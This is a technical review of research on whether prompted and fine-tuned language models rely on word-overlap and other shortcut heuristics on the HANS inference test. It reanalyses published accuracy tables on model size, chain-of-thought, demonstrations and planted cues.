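Mistral, by contrast, answered "non-entailment" more often than "entailment". It got 82% of the non-entailment items right but only 54% of the entailment items, which works out to answering "entailment" 36% of the time. On the non-entailment items alone, it ranks close to GPT-4, but its balanced accuracy is 68%, compared with 90% for GPT-4. Mistral also chose "neutral" too often on MNLI, so its pattern of errors on HANS looks like answer bias.

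GPT-4 scored perfectly on rearranged words but got 64% on PAWS, the paraphrase test in which word order changes the meaning, compared with 74% on ordinary question pairs. Gemini-Pro fell from 76% on the ordinary pairs to 47% on PAWS, where GPT-3.5 did best of the eight models at 74% and the five open models scored about 50%. Yuan and colleagues also found that the models called more pairs duplicates on PAWS than on the ordinary set, which is the error that relying on word overlap would produce. The HANS templates are probably easier than PAWS because they use only a handful of nouns and verbs.

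### Do larger models follow the heuristics more?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, unless they reason in writing first. If true, this would be inverse scaling, the subject of a contest that a later section describes. Their main evidence comes from Meta's Llama-2-Chat models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

The most striking comparison is on lexical overlap items with demonstrations. The 70B model got 100% of the entailment items right and 3.6% of the non-entailment items. The 7B model got 66.5% and 75.3%. The share of "entailment" answers is therefore

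70B: (100 + 100 − 3.6) / 2 = 98.2%

7B: (66.5 + 100 − 75.3) / 2 = 45.6%

The larger model gave almost nothing but "entailment", and its balanced accuracy was 52%, against 71% for the smaller one. Taken alone, this supports the claim. Here is the same calculation for the whole family, with balanced accuracy first in each cell and the share of "entailment" answers second:

| Size | Demonstrations | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
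|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | none | 58% / 68% | 60% / 63% | 43% / 68% |
| 13B | none | 71% / 78% | 53% / 97% | 48% / 98% |
| 70B | none | 54% / 63% | 58% / 54% | 56% / 71% |
| 7B | three | 71% / 46% | 56% / 47% | 45% / 61% |
| 13B | three | 73% / 75% | 50% / 87% | 52% / 90% |
| 70B | three | 52% / 98% | 51% / 98% | 51% / 99% |

Without demonstrations, the overall share of "entailment" answers showed no trend with model size. It was highest for the 13B model and lowest for the 70B, which was slightly below the 7B. On constituent items, however, balanced accuracy rose with size, from 43% for the 7B model to 48% for the 13B and 56% for the 70B.

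With demonstrations, the share of "entailment" answers, averaged over the three heuristics, rises with model size from 51% to 84% to 98%. Balanced accuracy differs much less, at 57%, 58% and 51%. None of the three models did the task well, so comparing them reveals little about how size affects reasoning. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that three MNLI pairs in the prompt pushed the larger Llama-2-Chat models towards "entailment" on HANS.

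MNLI scores offer a partial check on whether that push towards "entailment" is a response to overlap or a general answer bias. With demonstrations, the 70B model scored 57.8% on MNLI. Only a third of MNLI pairs are entailment, so at least 24% of its answers there were something else, compared with under 2% on HANS. Something about the HANS items moved it towards "entailment", and full overlap is the obvious candidate. With the same demonstrations, ChatGLM3 got every entailment item in HANS right and every non-entailment item wrong. But its HANS scores are not evidence of a heuristic, because it scored only 35.6% on MNLI, about what a model would get by answering "entailment" every time.

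The result also seems to depend on the demonstrations. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 65.7% on HANS with eight examples from SNLI. That is a poor score, but too high for a model that always answers "entailment", which would score 50%.

Yuan and colleagues see the same pattern in Llama 3, which they tested in two sizes without demonstrations. The evidence there is mixed:

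| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, entailment / non-entailment | 84.3% / 89.2% | 88.3% / 48.3% | 79.0% / 40.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, entailment / non-entailment | 94.3% / 96.8% | 99.7% / 39.9% | 83.9% / 11.1% |

The larger model did better on both entailment and non-entailment items in the lexical overlap category. On subsequence items, it lost 8 points on non-entailment and gained 11 on entailment, so its balanced accuracy rose slightly. Balanced accuracy fell only on constituent items, from 60% to 48%. That decline is serious because the model scored 11% on the non-entailment constituent items, about as low as BERT.

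In an open peer review, *Review of: "Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?"*, Lituiev (2025) called the claim about size "not uniformly supported" and pointed out that Yuan and colleagues do not discuss why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do not fit it. OpenAI has not published their sizes, but GPT-4, the later and more capable model, did better in every cell of the table above. Size also mostly helped the fine-tuned and base models in the previous section. Together, these results make it hard to believe that larger models do worse as a general rule.

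### Demonstrations from HANS itself

The MNLI demonstrations affected GPT-3.5 much as they did the 70B Llama. GPT-3.5's share of "entailment" answers rose from 52% to 85%, and its accuracy on non-entailment items fell from 61% to 24%. Yuan and colleagues suspected that the model was picking up a bias from the demonstrations, so they replaced the MNLI pairs with pairs from the test sets and excluded the new pairs from the test.

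With HANS pairs in the prompt, GPT-3.5 got 83% of the entailment items right, up from 65% without demonstrations, while its accuracy on non-entailment items stayed at 61%. Balanced accuracy rose from 63% to 72%. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that HANS demonstrations, though better than MNLI demonstrations, are worse than none. The model did slightly worse only on two of the three sets of non-entailment items, subsequence and constituent, by 2 and 5 points. So GPT-3.5 could learn something useful about HANS from a prompt if the examples resembled the test. The experiment doesn't show how much of that was grammar and how much was the format.

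### Chain-of-thought

Yuan and colleagues write that chain-of-thought "notably reduces shortcut reliance", and Lituiev accepted this claim. One of Yuan and colleagues' two main examples is Llama-2-Chat 13B, whose accuracy on non-entailment constituent items rose from 0.8% to 41.7% with chain-of-thought. Its accuracy on the entailment items, however, fell from 95.9% to 53.9%, and its balanced accuracy went from 48.4% to 47.8%. The model no longer answered "entailment" on nearly every item, but it was no better at telling the two classes apart.

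The other example is GPT-4, which gained 14 points on non-entailment constituent items. It lost 12 on non-entailment subsequence items, where it fell from 73.5% to 61.3%. Averaging over all six cells gives this balanced accuracy for each model and prompt:

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, with demonstrations | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
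| Gemini-Pro | 74% | 74% | 70% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 70% | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 59% | 65% | 69% |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 56% | 51% | 59% | 64% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 57% | 58% | 57% | 53% |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 54% | 57% | 53% | 55% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 53% | 50% | 54% | 53% |

The mean score over the eight models is 64% or 65% in every column, but the mean share of "entailment" answers varies more. It is 62% for direct answers, 75% with demonstrations, and 58% for chain-of-thought without demonstrations. On HANS, the prompts therefore mainly changed how often the models answered "entailment". A few models did improve. Mistral gained 7 points from reasoning without demonstrations. With demonstrations, the 70B Llama scored 13 points higher when it reasoned first than when it answered directly, partly because its direct answers were so poor.

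Llama 3 70B is the most dramatic case. On constituent items, chain-of-thought raised its accuracy on non-entailment from 11% to 72% but lowered it on entailment from 84% to 49%. Balanced accuracy still improved, from 48% to 60%, but by far less than accuracy on non-entailment.

Written reasoning gives limited help, partly because some responses apply the heuristic in the reasoning itself. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis "The professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro wrote that the hypothesis restates the same idea and that the two sentences are syntactically identical. The response never identified who did the recommending, so the extra text gave the model no basis for correcting its answer.

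A model's final answer may also contradict its reasoning. For the premise "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers", one model's reasoning misread the sentence and concluded that the managers introduced the bankers, making the hypothesis true, but its final answer was "neutral". This answer is correct because "neutral" counts as non-entailment.

To measure such contradictions automatically, Yuan and colleagues had a separate NLI model compare every pair of steps in a response, and they marked the response as inconsistent if any pair looked contradictory. By this measure only 11% of GPT-4's responses to non-entailment lexical overlap items were consistent, although all of its answers were right. The likely reason is that a good explanation of such an item has to state both that the doctors visited the lawyer and that in the hypothesis the lawyer visited the doctors, and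 a contradiction detector will flag that pair. Lituiev objected that nobody had checked the measure against human judgements. For HANS, at least, it seems to mark correct explanations as inconsistent.

### How a new bias raised GPT-4o's score

GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI with the same yes-or-no prompt. To test whether it would do better with the meaning of each sentence spelled out, Min, Yang and Wein used a parser to turn both sentences into Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) graphs, which show who did what to whom, and added the graphs to the prompt.

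HANS accuracy rose to 87%, while MNLI accuracy fell to 75%. The model answered "No" 1,759 more times on HANS and 2,274 more times on MNLI.

From these counts one can work out roughly where the extra "No" answers went. HANS has 30,000 items, so 1,759 answers are 5.9% of it, and accuracy rose by about 5 points. By the formulas for *E* and *N*,

change in *E* ≈ 5 − 5.9 ≈ −1 point

change in *N* ≈ 5 + 5.9 ≈ +11 points

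Nearly all the extra "No" answers on HANS were therefore right, though each of these figures could be off by a point because the published accuracies are whole percentages. On HANS alone, the graphs look like a clear success, even when both classes are counted.

Accuracy on MNLI fell by 16 points. The 91% must refer to entailment against the other two labels together, because a "Yes" or "No" cannot separate neutral from contradiction. The test has around 10,000 pairs, so the drop means about 1,600 fewer correct answers. The model gave about 2,274 more "No" answers than before, and to produce that drop, about 1,900 of them must have been wrong and about 300 right. Only about 3,300 of the pairs are entailment, so the model now rejected more than half of the true inferences in MNLI, in addition to the few it had rejected before.

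Min and colleagues attribute this to the graphs exaggerating small differences in wording. A different verb or a passive can change much of an AMR, even though AMRs are meant to abstract away from wording. One MNLI premise contains "everything you're looking for is available", and its hypothesis is that everything can be found. The premise entails the hypothesis, but their graphs score only 27.7 out of 100 for similarity. A model that answers "No" because the graphs don't match will get this example wrong.

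The same habit works well on HANS, because a true hypothesis there reuses the premise's words and usually has a similar graph, while swapping subject and object changes who fills each role. GPT-4o seems to have replaced one cue with another, and HANS contains no items on which the new cue fails. Its designers built it to catch models that predict "entailment" too often, so a change that makes such a model predict it less often will tend to raise its score, whether or not the model has good grounds for the change. Detecting this requires true inferences in different words, which MNLI has and HANS lacks by design.

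The graphs alone were not much use. When given only the graphs, without the sentences, GPT-4o scored 70% on HANS and 68% on MNLI, where always answering "No" would be right about two thirds of the time.

### Written explanations

A tester can attach to each demonstration an explanation of why its label is correct, instead of asking for reasoning. The model then writes its own explanation before it answers. He et al. tried this with five models and eight demonstrations from SNLI. They compared explanations by human annotators with ones GPT-3.5 wrote after seeing one human example for each label.

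| Model | No explanations | Human-written | Written by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54.0% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| Zephyr 7B | 71.0% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| Vicuna 30B | 69.4% | 62.9% | 74.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.7% | 65.2% | 73.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.4% | 71.0% | 76.0% |

The human explanations lowered HANS accuracy for four of the five models, while those GPT-3.5 wrote after seeing human examples raised it for all five, by 4 to 8 points. Three of the four people who rated samples of both kinds preferred the ones by GPT-3.5. When GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations without seeing human examples, four of the five models did worse on HANS than with no explanations. The gains are also noisy, as Llama 2's score with the GPT-3.5 explanations based on human examples had a standard deviation of 8.5 points over four sets of demonstrations.

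Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, repeated the comparison with newer models and added a variant in which each demonstration comes with an explanation for every possible label, even the wrong ones. The model must also explain every label before choosing the one with the best explanation. GPT-4o wrote all the explanations for the demonstrations.

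| Model | No explanations | For the correct label | For every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 86.4% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1% | 78.3% | 85.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.0% | 84.1% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 74.7% | 78.5% | 81.7% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 12 points and DeepSeek-R1-8B gained 7. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which started highest, barely changed, and a change of a point or two is within the variation between sets of demonstrations. Without explanations, GPT-4o scored 6 points higher here than it did in Min and colleagues' tests, which illustrates how much scores depend on the prompt.

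Honda and Oka published only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether their explanations made the models better at recognizing false inferences or only corrected a bias toward one answer. Given the GPT-4o results with graphs, it would be useful to see accuracy on true inferences as well. There is some reason for suspicion, because explaining every label lowered accuracy on SNLI, the source of the demonstrations, for four of the five models. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 90% to 83%. Honda and Oka attribute the drop to generated reasoning that doesn't quite match the way people labelled SNLI. However, on a sample from ANLI, a harder inference test, GPT-4o switched from "neutral" to a definite answer more often than the reverse, so the models were not just becoming more reluctant to commit to an answer.

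### The newest scores

No HANS score for a general-purpose model from late 2025 or 2026 seems to have been published. The newest results for prompted models are from 2025 and cover GPT-4o, the two Gemini models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-8B, all of which newer models have since superseded. DeepSeek-R1-8B is the only reasoning model among them, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It is a small Llama model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and it got only 60% on SNLI with plain demonstrations, so its HANS result is weak evidence of how large reasoning models would do.

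Researchers still use HANS, but mostly to study training methods on older models. In September 2026, Gao and colleagues published scores for fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports scores between 50% and 57% for models from the OPT and OLMo 2 families after training on only 32 SNLI examples. Published scores on inference datasets are scarce partly because developers now test on broad benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, as Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis note in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026). The five models in their study date from 2024 and early 2025, and all have 9 billion parameters or fewer.

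*Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) includes one of a few recent tests similar to HANS. Its 200 pairs follow a single HANS-like pattern, such as "The girl who greets the dog laughs" with the hypotheses "The girl laughs" and "The dog laughs". A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 65.5%. GPT-4o scored 85% when it saw a generated picture of the premise instead of the sentence, which was meant to prevent reliance on word overlap. Most of its mistakes came from faulty pictures. A second method, which measured how well the picture and hypothesis matched, scored only 56%, apparently because it detected whether the girl, the dog and the laughing were all present but not who was laughing.

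Answer bias also persists in some small models. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), several models answered the same 42,000 inference prompts, which were built from templates and included no demonstrations. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 gave nearly every prompt the same label, and OLMo 3 and Granite could do only parts of the task. Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 did the task reliably. The models are similar in size, so the difference must come from how their developers trained them.

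For large reasoning models, the nearest evidence comes from *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), which tests models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. Some sentences describe plausible events and others implausible ones, so a model that guesses from plausibility, a cue HANS excludes by design, will fail on the implausible ones. At one of the higher levels of nesting, Claude's accuracy on easy questions rose by 49 points for implausible sentences and 14 for plausible ones when it reasoned before answering, as one would expect if reasoning made it rely less on plausibility and more on grammar. But Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences, and the reasoning models still answered only about 60% of the hardest questions about deeply nested sentences correctly.

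## What models pick up from correlations among demonstrations

Shared words correlate with entailment in MNLI, which misleads models fine-tuned on it, and the same correlation can occur on a small scale in a prompt. If every demonstration labelled "entailment" reuses the premise's words and no other demonstration does, a rule about word overlap explains the labels as well as a rule about meaning. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, distinguish between shortcuts a model acquires from its demonstrations and those it already has. Several experiments from 2023 tested whether models acquire new shortcuts from a prompt, and their results seem to conflict.

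### Ordinary and challenge examples in the prompt

Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, compared fine-tuned RoBERTa with two families of prompted models: the LLaMA base models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, and Alpaca, their instruction-tuned version. The tasks were inference, paraphrase detection and question answering, each with an ordinary dataset, such as MNLI, and one or more challenge sets, such as HANS. RoBERTa was trained on thousands of examples, while the prompted models were given five.

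Weber and colleagues first gave every model ordinary examples and tested it on both kinds of data. They adjusted the scores so that chance performance counts as zero, then fitted a line through the origin:

challenge score ≈ β × ordinary score

A slope β of 1 means that a model does as well on the challenge set as on ordinary data, and a slope of 0 means that nothing it learned from the ordinary examples carries over. On all three tasks, the prompted models' slopes were significantly closer to 1 than RoBERTa's, and the instruction-tuned models did slightly better than the base models.

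A slope below 1 could also mean that the challenge items are harder. Weber and colleagues therefore ran a second test, comparing each model's scores on the challenge items after ordinary examples with its scores after examples that included challenge items. RoBERTa did much better with challenge items in its training data. The prompted models scored almost the same either way. In an analysis of variance, the kind of demonstration had no significant effect on their scores (p = 0.72), whereas model size had a large one. If the runs were evenly split between the two kinds of demonstration, the published figures imply an average difference of about 0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7.

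This is good evidence that ordinary demonstrations do little harm, but it doesn't show that prompted models are robust to misleading correlations. A model whose answers didn't depend on its demonstrations would also score the same with either kind. And five MNLI pairs seldom illustrate the overlap heuristic. Fewer than 2% of MNLI pairs have full overlap, so at least nine prompts in ten would contain no such pair. The slopes also pool HANS with ANLI, which tests much more than overlap.

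One can calculate a similar ratio for newer models from Honda and Oka's SNLI and HANS scores. With chance set to zero, the HANS score is 0.88 times the SNLI score for GPT-4o, 0.87 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.57 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A high ratio is not always a good sign, since DeepSeek-R1-8B's ratio is 1.25 only because it did so badly on SNLI. Honda and Oka did not try replacing their SNLI demonstrations with HANS items, so their scores can't show how much of the shortfall on HANS the demonstrations caused.

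### The same model, prompted and fine-tuned

Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with RoBERTa is not fair. The prompted models were far larger and saw far fewer examples, and annotators had written some challenge items to fool fine-tuned models.

In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023), Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues removed most of these differences. They used seven OPT models, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data. They gave each model 16 examples, either as demonstrations or as fine-tuning data, and then tested it on the lexical overlap part of HANS. The examples came from MNLI with the neutral pairs removed, or from RTE, a smaller inference dataset.

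Fine-tuning did as well as prompting or better. With MNLI examples, it led by 9 points for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 8 points for the 13-billion one; with RTE examples, it led by 12 and 11 points, respectively. At 30 billion parameters, the two methods were within 2 points of each other. Most of the prompted models stayed close to chance on HANS, and with MNLI demonstrations even the largest did well in only four of ten runs.

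Fine-tuning on more data, up to 128 examples, also raised the larger models' accuracy on HANS, but not the smallest model's. So fine-tuning itself probably didn't make RoBERTa look fragile compared with LLaMA. Size explains part of the difference, and Mosbach and colleagues point out that earlier studies also compared models of very different sizes, such as GPT-3 and RoBERTa-large, which is 500 times smaller.

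The fine-tuned models' results depended on when training stopped. The figures above come from versions chosen for accuracy on ordinary data. When Mosbach and colleagues chose versions by HANS accuracy instead, some smaller models also did well, and 50 HANS items were enough to find the good versions. They note that in practice, someone with labelled challenge items could make better use of them as training data.

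### Demonstrations that fit two rules

Random demonstrations rarely contain a clear correlation between label and overlap, so a more direct test has to build one in. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave GPT-3 prompts with 16 MNLI pairs, of which eight were entailment pairs with full overlap and eight were non-entailment pairs without it. The labels were "1" and "0", with no instruction, so nothing in the prompt favoured meaning over overlap. They then tested the model on pairs where meaning and overlap give different labels, half of them non-entailment pairs with full overlap and half entailment pairs without it. A model that always gave the same answer would match each rule on exactly half of these pairs, so answer bias could not be mistaken for reliance on a heuristic.

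Si and colleagues did the same with other cues, such as whether the text came from a government document or fiction. The table shows how often the answers followed the cue rather than entailment.

| Cue | GPT-3, base model | text-davinci-002, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Government text or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Government text or telephone call | 89.1% | 39.5% |
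| Length of the hypothesis | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9% | 34.7% |

The base model usually followed overlap, while the instruction-tuned model usually followed entailment. Instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks, which would make "does one sentence follow from the other?" an obvious guess about what the labels mean. The two models also differ in their pretraining data, so instruction tuning may not be the only cause. The 39.2% figure doesn't show much skill either, since it means text-davinci-002 gave the right inference label on only about 61% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

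Si and colleagues also tried to make the models follow each cue. Instructing text-davinci-002 to use genre raised its use of the government-or-fiction cue from 28.7% to 70.7%, but instructing it to use overlap slightly lowered its use of overlap, to 35.4%. They then replaced half of the demonstrations with pairs whose labels matched overlap and contradicted entailment, which raised the use of overlap only to 51.9%. So an instruction-tuned model from 2022 was already hard to push towards the overlap heuristic through the prompt.

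Examples that showed which task was intended helped, but less than one might hope. Averaged over inference, question answering and toxicity detection, they raised accuracy on the intended labels from 39.5% to 52.4% for the base model and from 59.1% to 68.5% for text-davinci-002.

### HANS items that all have the same label

*DecodingTrust*, a 2023 evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, includes a test that uses HANS items to build a correlation into the prompt. It covers six constructions, each with an entailed and a non-entailed version. In one condition, the prompt has eight entailed items of a single construction and eight non-entailed pairs from SNLI. In the other, the eight HANS items are non-entailed and the SNLI pairs are entailed. The model then answers "yes" or "no" to 2,000 new items of that construction, half of them entailed. All the demonstrations have correct labels, but a model that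 always gives the answer the construction had in the prompt will get half of the test items wrong.

Each cell below gives accuracy, then the gap in accuracy between entailment and non-entailment items, both in percentage points. Scores with demonstrations are averages over five random samples.

| Construction | Model | No demonstrations | HANS items all "yes" | HANS items all "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
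| Passive | GPT-3.5 | 100 / 1 | 97 / 6 | 95 / 8 |
| Passive | GPT-4 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Relative clause, words rearranged | GPT-3.5 | 90 / 16 | 96 / 7 | 90 / 9 |
| Relative clause, words rearranged | GPT-4 | 98 / 2 | 100 / 1 | 99 / 1 |
| Relative clause, stretch copied | GPT-3.5 | 91 / 10 | 83 / 23 | 90 / 6 |
| Relative clause, stretch copied | GPT-4 | 95 / 9 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 0 |
| Prepositional phrase | GPT-3.5 | 89 / 16 | 92 / 11 | 85 / 22 |
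| Prepositional phrase | GPT-4 | 96 / 8 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Clause under a verb | GPT-3.5 | 59 / 81 | 56 / 86 | 78 / 30 |
| Clause under a verb | GPT-4 | 58 / 84 | 67 / 66 | 51 / 98 |
| Adverb | GPT-3.5 | 57 / 85 | 54 / 92 | 80 / 39 |
| Adverb | GPT-4 | 85 / 29 | 80 / 39 | 97 / 5 |

On four of the six constructions, GPT-4 scored 99% or 100% with either set of demonstrations, even when the HANS items were all "yes" and the SNLI pairs all "no", a pattern close to what the overlap heuristic predicts. Averaged over all the constructions, the one-sided demonstrations raised accuracy by about 2 points for both models. GPT-3.5 scored lower with demonstrations than without them in seven of the twelve conditions, and GPT-4 did so in two. *DecodingTrust* lists passives among the constructions that misled the models, but GPT-4 made no errors on them and GPT-3.5 lost at most 5 points.

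Results changed most for clauses embedded under verbs and for adverbs, where the answer depends on the meaning of one word. "The professors knew that the students ran" entails "The students ran", but "The professors believed that the students ran" does not. Similarly, "clearly" supports an inference that "hopefully" blocks. Eight examples with verbs like "believed" give a model no information about "knew", so it has to rely on a distinction learned in training or fall back on the pattern in the prompt.

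GPT-4's 51% on clauses under verbs is an extreme case. Given the 98-point gap between the two classes, it got 100% of one class right and 2% of the other. *DecodingTrust* doesn't report which class scored higher, but the eight demonstrations of this construction were all labelled "no", so GPT-4 was almost certainly answering "no" to nearly everything. That would mean it was rejecting valid inferences with full overlap, the opposite of the error HANS was designed to catch.

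It is harder to tell which answer GPT-4 favoured without demonstrations, when it got 100% of one class right and 16% of the other. The gap shrank when the HANS items were labelled "yes" and grew when they were labelled "no", as expected if the model already favoured "no". The results of Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that it favoured "yes". With their prompt, GPT-4 got 96.7% of the entailed constituent items right. Clauses under verbs make up a fifth of those items, so it must have accepted at least 83% of that fifth. If it also favoured "yes" in the *DecodingTrust* test, the demonstrations reversed nearly all of its answers, although its accuracy fell only from 58% to 51%.

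GPT-3.5 showed the pattern expected from the overlap heuristics. On both these constructions, its gap grew slightly with "yes" demonstrations and shrank a great deal with "no" demonstrations, so it probably favoured "yes" to begin with. When every HANS item in the prompt was a "no", the one-sided prompt offset this bias and raised accuracy on clauses under verbs from 59% to 78%.

The cue in this experiment is broader than a grammatical construction. HANS sentences come from templates and SNLI sentences don't, so a model could also have learned to answer "no" to sentences about lawyers and senators. The test can't separate these possibilities because it includes no ordinary items.

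Six open models with about 7 billion parameters averaged between 59% and 70% with the same demonstrations. *DecodingTrust* gives no scores for them without demonstrations, so these results don't show whether the correlation misled them or they couldn't do the task. Nobody seems to have published results for models from 2025 or 2026, which may well distinguish "knew" from "believed" easily.

### Planted words and sentences

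Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted cues unrelated to the task, mostly in sentiment classification, where the model labels a review positive or negative. In a prompt with four demonstrations, they added a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the end of every review with one label. They then added the same text to test reviews with the other label. A model that had linked the text to the first label would get these wrong.

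The cue cut accuracy substantially, in some cases to well below chance. GPT-2 large fell from 63% to 22% on one set of film reviews after Tang and colleagues inserted a single word as the cue. Random guessing would have left accuracy near 50%, so the model must have been following the word. Two controls support this reading. Accuracy changed little when only the prompt contained the cue (mostly under 5 points) or when only the test reviews did (under 4 points).

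Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on planted cues. The table shows their results for the OPT models, averaged over three sentiment datasets and one offensive-language dataset.

| Model | Accuracy without the cue | Drop, planted word | Drop, planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 84% | 9 points | 30 points |
| OPT 2.7B | 83% | 5 points | 31 points |
| OPT 6.7B | 87% | 9 points | 30 points |
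| OPT 13B | 90% | 19 points | 33 points |

The 13-billion-parameter model lost about twice as much accuracy as any other with a planted word, but the three smaller models showed no trend with size. The largest model started from a higher score, so it was still slightly more accurate than the smallest after this drop, at 57% against 55%. Size made almost no difference with a planted sentence.

The GPT-2 comparison, which Tang and colleagues also cite, is even weaker evidence. A planted word lowered the small GPT-2's score by only about 1 point on average and the large one's by 34. But the small model was already near chance, at 50% to 52%, so its steady score doesn't show robustness. On product reviews, a planted sentence lowered the small model's score to about 10%.

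They report the same effect of model size in information extraction, where the model has to copy a film director's name from a text. They put a marker around the director's name in the demonstrations and around an actor's name in the test. Their results for OPT, if anything, show the opposite effect. With one type of marker, the drop in performance shrank from 15.6 points for the smallest OPT model to 6.6 for the largest.

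Some of Tang and colleagues' other results are more convincing. Writing style also worked as a cue when all the demonstrations with one label imitated Shakespeare or the Bible. Choosing the demonstrations that gave the best accuracy on ordinary reviews did not protect the models. Adding more demonstrations generally reduced the damage. With eight demonstrations, a cue in one did more harm than a cue in four. Perhaps the model copies the label of the demonstration most like the test review, in which case one match is enough, but they did not test that explanation.

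### Faint and obvious correlations

The simplest explanation for these seemingly conflicting results is that the correlations differed in strength. Five random MNLI pairs give a model almost no evidence that overlap predicts entailment, whereas in the experiments with planted cues, every demonstration with the cue had the same label.

None of these studies fully tested this explanation, which would require keeping the model and test the same and varying only how reliably the cue predicts the label. The closest is another experiment in *DecodingTrust*, on sentiment, which added the nonsense word "cf" to eight of sixteen demonstration reviews and labelled those eight "positive". When the demonstrations were a random mix of positive and negative reviews, GPT-4 labelled only 11% of test reviews containing "cf" as "positive". When all sixteen were really negative, so that only "cf" could explain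 the "positive" labels, the figure was 89%. For GPT-3.5, it rose from 17% to 30%.

The strength of the correlation can't be the only factor, though, because it was perfect in the HANS prompts and GPT-4 still made no errors on passives. GPT-4 could already do this task without demonstrations. The prompts changed its answers considerably on clauses under verbs and adverbs, where its accuracy without demonstrations was lower. Prior ability doesn't explain everything either. OPT 13B classified 96% of one set of film reviews correctly, yet a planted sentence lowered its accuracy by 34 points. It is a much weaker model than GPT-4 and had no instruction tuning, and either difference could matter.

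Ordinary demonstrations can also change a model's answers without teaching it a correlation. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, three MNLI pairs moved GPT-3.5 strongly towards "entailment" on HANS, though three such pairs will seldom include even one with full overlap. Demonstrations that do contain a relevant correlation may help only on similar examples. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that HANS demonstrations helped MT-NLG less when they came from subcases other than the one being tested.

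Song and colleagues repeat the claim that larger models are more prone to shortcuts, and suggest this is because they are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from a prompt, including the link between a planted cue and a label. The "cf" results fit this explanation, as GPT-4 learned the link far more readily than GPT-3.5 did. On HANS, however, GPT-4 was harder to mislead than GPT-3.5. A stronger model may be better both at spotting a pattern in the prompt and at recognizing the intended task, so the outcome would depend on whether the prompt makes the pattern or the intended task more plausible. In Hindsight Neglect, discussed later, the demonstrations fit a wrong rule as well as the right one.

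How a model responds to a misleading cue in its examples also depends on how it learned to use examples. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, from scratch to classify birds from a series of labelled examples. The background, land or water, matched the type of bird in 90% of the examples. With conventional training, the model memorized the task and ignored the examples, doing no better on birds with mismatched backgrounds after 512 examples than after two. Scrambling the input features differently for each series forced the model to use the examples, but it still relied on the background when that was easy to detect.

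To remedy this, Harutyunyan and colleagues kept the correlation in the examples during training but removed it from the birds the model had to classify, so relying on the background no longer helped. The model then matched or beat models trained with standard methods, including a method designed to resist such cues. It resisted different misleading cues in new tasks only after they trained it on many artificial tasks of that kind, and it still performed poorly when the new cue was very strong. Language models learn to use demonstrations as a by-product of predicting text, an objective that doesn't specifically reward ignoring a cue that happens to fit every example.

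## Label words, label balance and the order of examples

Demonstrations can also change a model's answers through features unrelated to the text of the examples. The most frequent label, the last label and the words used as labels all affect the probability the model gives each answer, though none of them is evidence about the test item. On HANS, a tester could mistake the resulting bias toward one answer for an overlap heuristic.

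### Three biases in GPT-3

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) traced much of GPT-3's instability to three kinds of answer bias, including majority label bias, a preference for the label that most of the demonstrations have. With a single demonstration, the model often repeats that demonstration's label. On a topic-classification test with 14 labels, the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell from 36% with no demonstrations to 26% with one.

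Recency bias is a tendency to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the effect of the most common label. When the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative.

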